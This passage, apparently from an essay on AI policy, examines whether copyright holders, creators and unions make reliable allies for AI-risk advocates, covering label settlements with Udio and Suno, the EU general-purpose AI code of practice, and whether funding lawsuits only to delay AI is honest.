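Several large rights holders have already moved from suing AI companies to working with them. Universal Music sued the music generator Udio in 2024. In October 2025 the two companies settled and announced a joint service trained on licensed music. Warner Music made similar agreements with Udio and Suno the next month.

Disney, one of Hollywood's most powerful copyright owners, sued the image generator Midjourney in June 2025 over pictures of its characters. But that December it agreed to become a shareholder in a frontier developer, investing $1 billion in OpenAI and licensing more than 200 characters for OpenAI's video generator, Sora. The plan collapsed in March 2026, when OpenAI gave up Sora.

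The New York Times is suing OpenAI while licensing its articles to Amazon, which also trains AI models. The newspaper's chairman supported the Stealing Isn't Innovation campaign in January 2026. These positions are consistent because the newspaper objects to AI companies using its work without permission. A publisher can therefore win everything it asks for while AI development continues.

Creators may keep campaigning after they settle a lawsuit. Andrea Bartz, the lead plaintiff against Anthropic, signed the Stealing Isn't Innovation statement four months after Anthropic agreed to pay. Her settlement covered past copying, and other companies were still training without licences, so she still had a reason to campaign for licences, though not for a halt to AI development.

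Creators and rights holders may also disagree about a deal. Complete Music Update reports that musicians' groups have criticised the major record companies for being secretive about their agreements with Udio, Suno and others. A label can accept a licence that its musicians would have refused or think pays them too little. AI-risk advocates could then lose the label's money and lawyers but keep the musicians' support.

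Unions may be more reliable partners for AI-risk advocates than companies, because a licence fee doesn't replace a lost job. If an AI system can do a voice actor's work, one payment for her old recordings won't support her for the next 20 years. That may help explain why SAG-AFTRA backed SB 1047 and the Pro-Human declaration while the record companies' association backed neither.

But unions make deals too. In January 2024, SAG-AFTRA reached an agreement with the voice-technology company Replica Studios that lets performers license digital copies of their voices for video games. A union might accept steady pay and job guarantees from companies that continue to build dangerous systems. It would also have little reason to oppose a frontier model used only for scientific research.

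### The EU code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI shows that a developer can accept safety rules while rejecting copyright rules. The European Commission published it in July 2025 to help companies comply with the AI Act. The code is voluntary and has separate chapters on transparency, copyright and safety. The safety chapter applies only to models that pose systemic risk.

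Under the copyright chapter, a developer promises not to bypass paywalls when it collects web pages, to avoid known piracy sites and to respect machine-readable opt-outs. It must also try to prevent its models from reproducing protected works and give rights holders a way to complain. Under the safety chapter, a developer must assess severe risks such as loss of control, decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable, and protect its models from theft.

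OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, while Meta refused to sign. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. It said it supported AI safety but considered the copyright rules an overreach and other parts of the code harmful to innovation. The AI Act still requires xAI to have a copyright policy, so xAI must show in some other way that it complies.

xAI's choice to sign the safety chapter creates a problem for the alliance, because AI-risk advocates could welcome a promise that gives creators nothing, and creators could welcome a licence from a company that does no safety testing. Signing doesn't prove that xAI is careful, and a company may find it easier to promise risk assessments than to change how it collects data.

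Dozens of European organisations representing authors, performers, publishers and producers also objected to the code, saying in July 2025 that it and the related measures failed to protect rights holders. They wanted more detailed information about which works companies had used. Someone concerned only about catastrophic risk could consider the code a success if its safety chapter worked.

### Whether instrumental support is dishonest

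Even if the alliance works, supporting copyright claims just to delay AI may be dishonest, as Barnett and a critic of the 2022 proposal to fund lawsuits suggested. A donor might pay for a novelist's lawsuit out of fear that AI will cause human extinction, but talk in public only about the novelist's royalties. This may mislead the public and perhaps also the novelist, who might want to settle for a good licence while the donor hopes the case will last for years.

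Peter Thiel, the proposal's model for such a donor, kept his role in the Gawker litigation secret until journalists revealed it in 2016. Similar secrecy would be risky for AI-risk advocates, because they ask the public to trust warnings that most people can't check. If they misled people about a lawsuit, opponents could reasonably ask whether they were also exaggerating the danger of AI.

The usual reply is that people can support the same law for different reasons without deceiving anyone. A doctor may want fewer cars in a city to reduce asthma, while a cyclist may want fewer cars to make the roads safer. Barnett himself saw little harm in telling artists that he agreed with delaying AI but not for their reason. Ellen was open about his aim when he published his funding plan, because anyone could read in it that he wanted to restrain AI companies.

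This reply works only if advocates believe what they say. Someone who thinks AI training is fair use can't honestly tell a judge that it is theft, but could honestly argue that Congress should change the law to require payment, or ask for a safety law instead. An advocate who funds a creator's lawsuit should also let the creator decide whether to settle, since the legal claim is hers.

Most of the coalitions since 2024 pass this test fairly easily. The actors who supported SB 1047 wrote openly about catastrophic risk, and the people who signed the superintelligence statement knew they were calling for a prohibition. Blackburn's bill is a harder case because an AI-safety group that endorses the whole bill also lends support to its copyright provisions, even if the group praises only the safety testing. The group could avoid misleading anyone by saying whether it agrees with those provisions.

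The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that some people in AI safety were sponsoring social media posts and working with popular online creators such as Hank Green. One eight-week fellowship required participants to devote 60% of their content to AI's effects on society, including job losses and the risk of catastrophe. Viewers can judge sponsored content fairly if creators say who paid for it and remain free to disagree with the sponsor.
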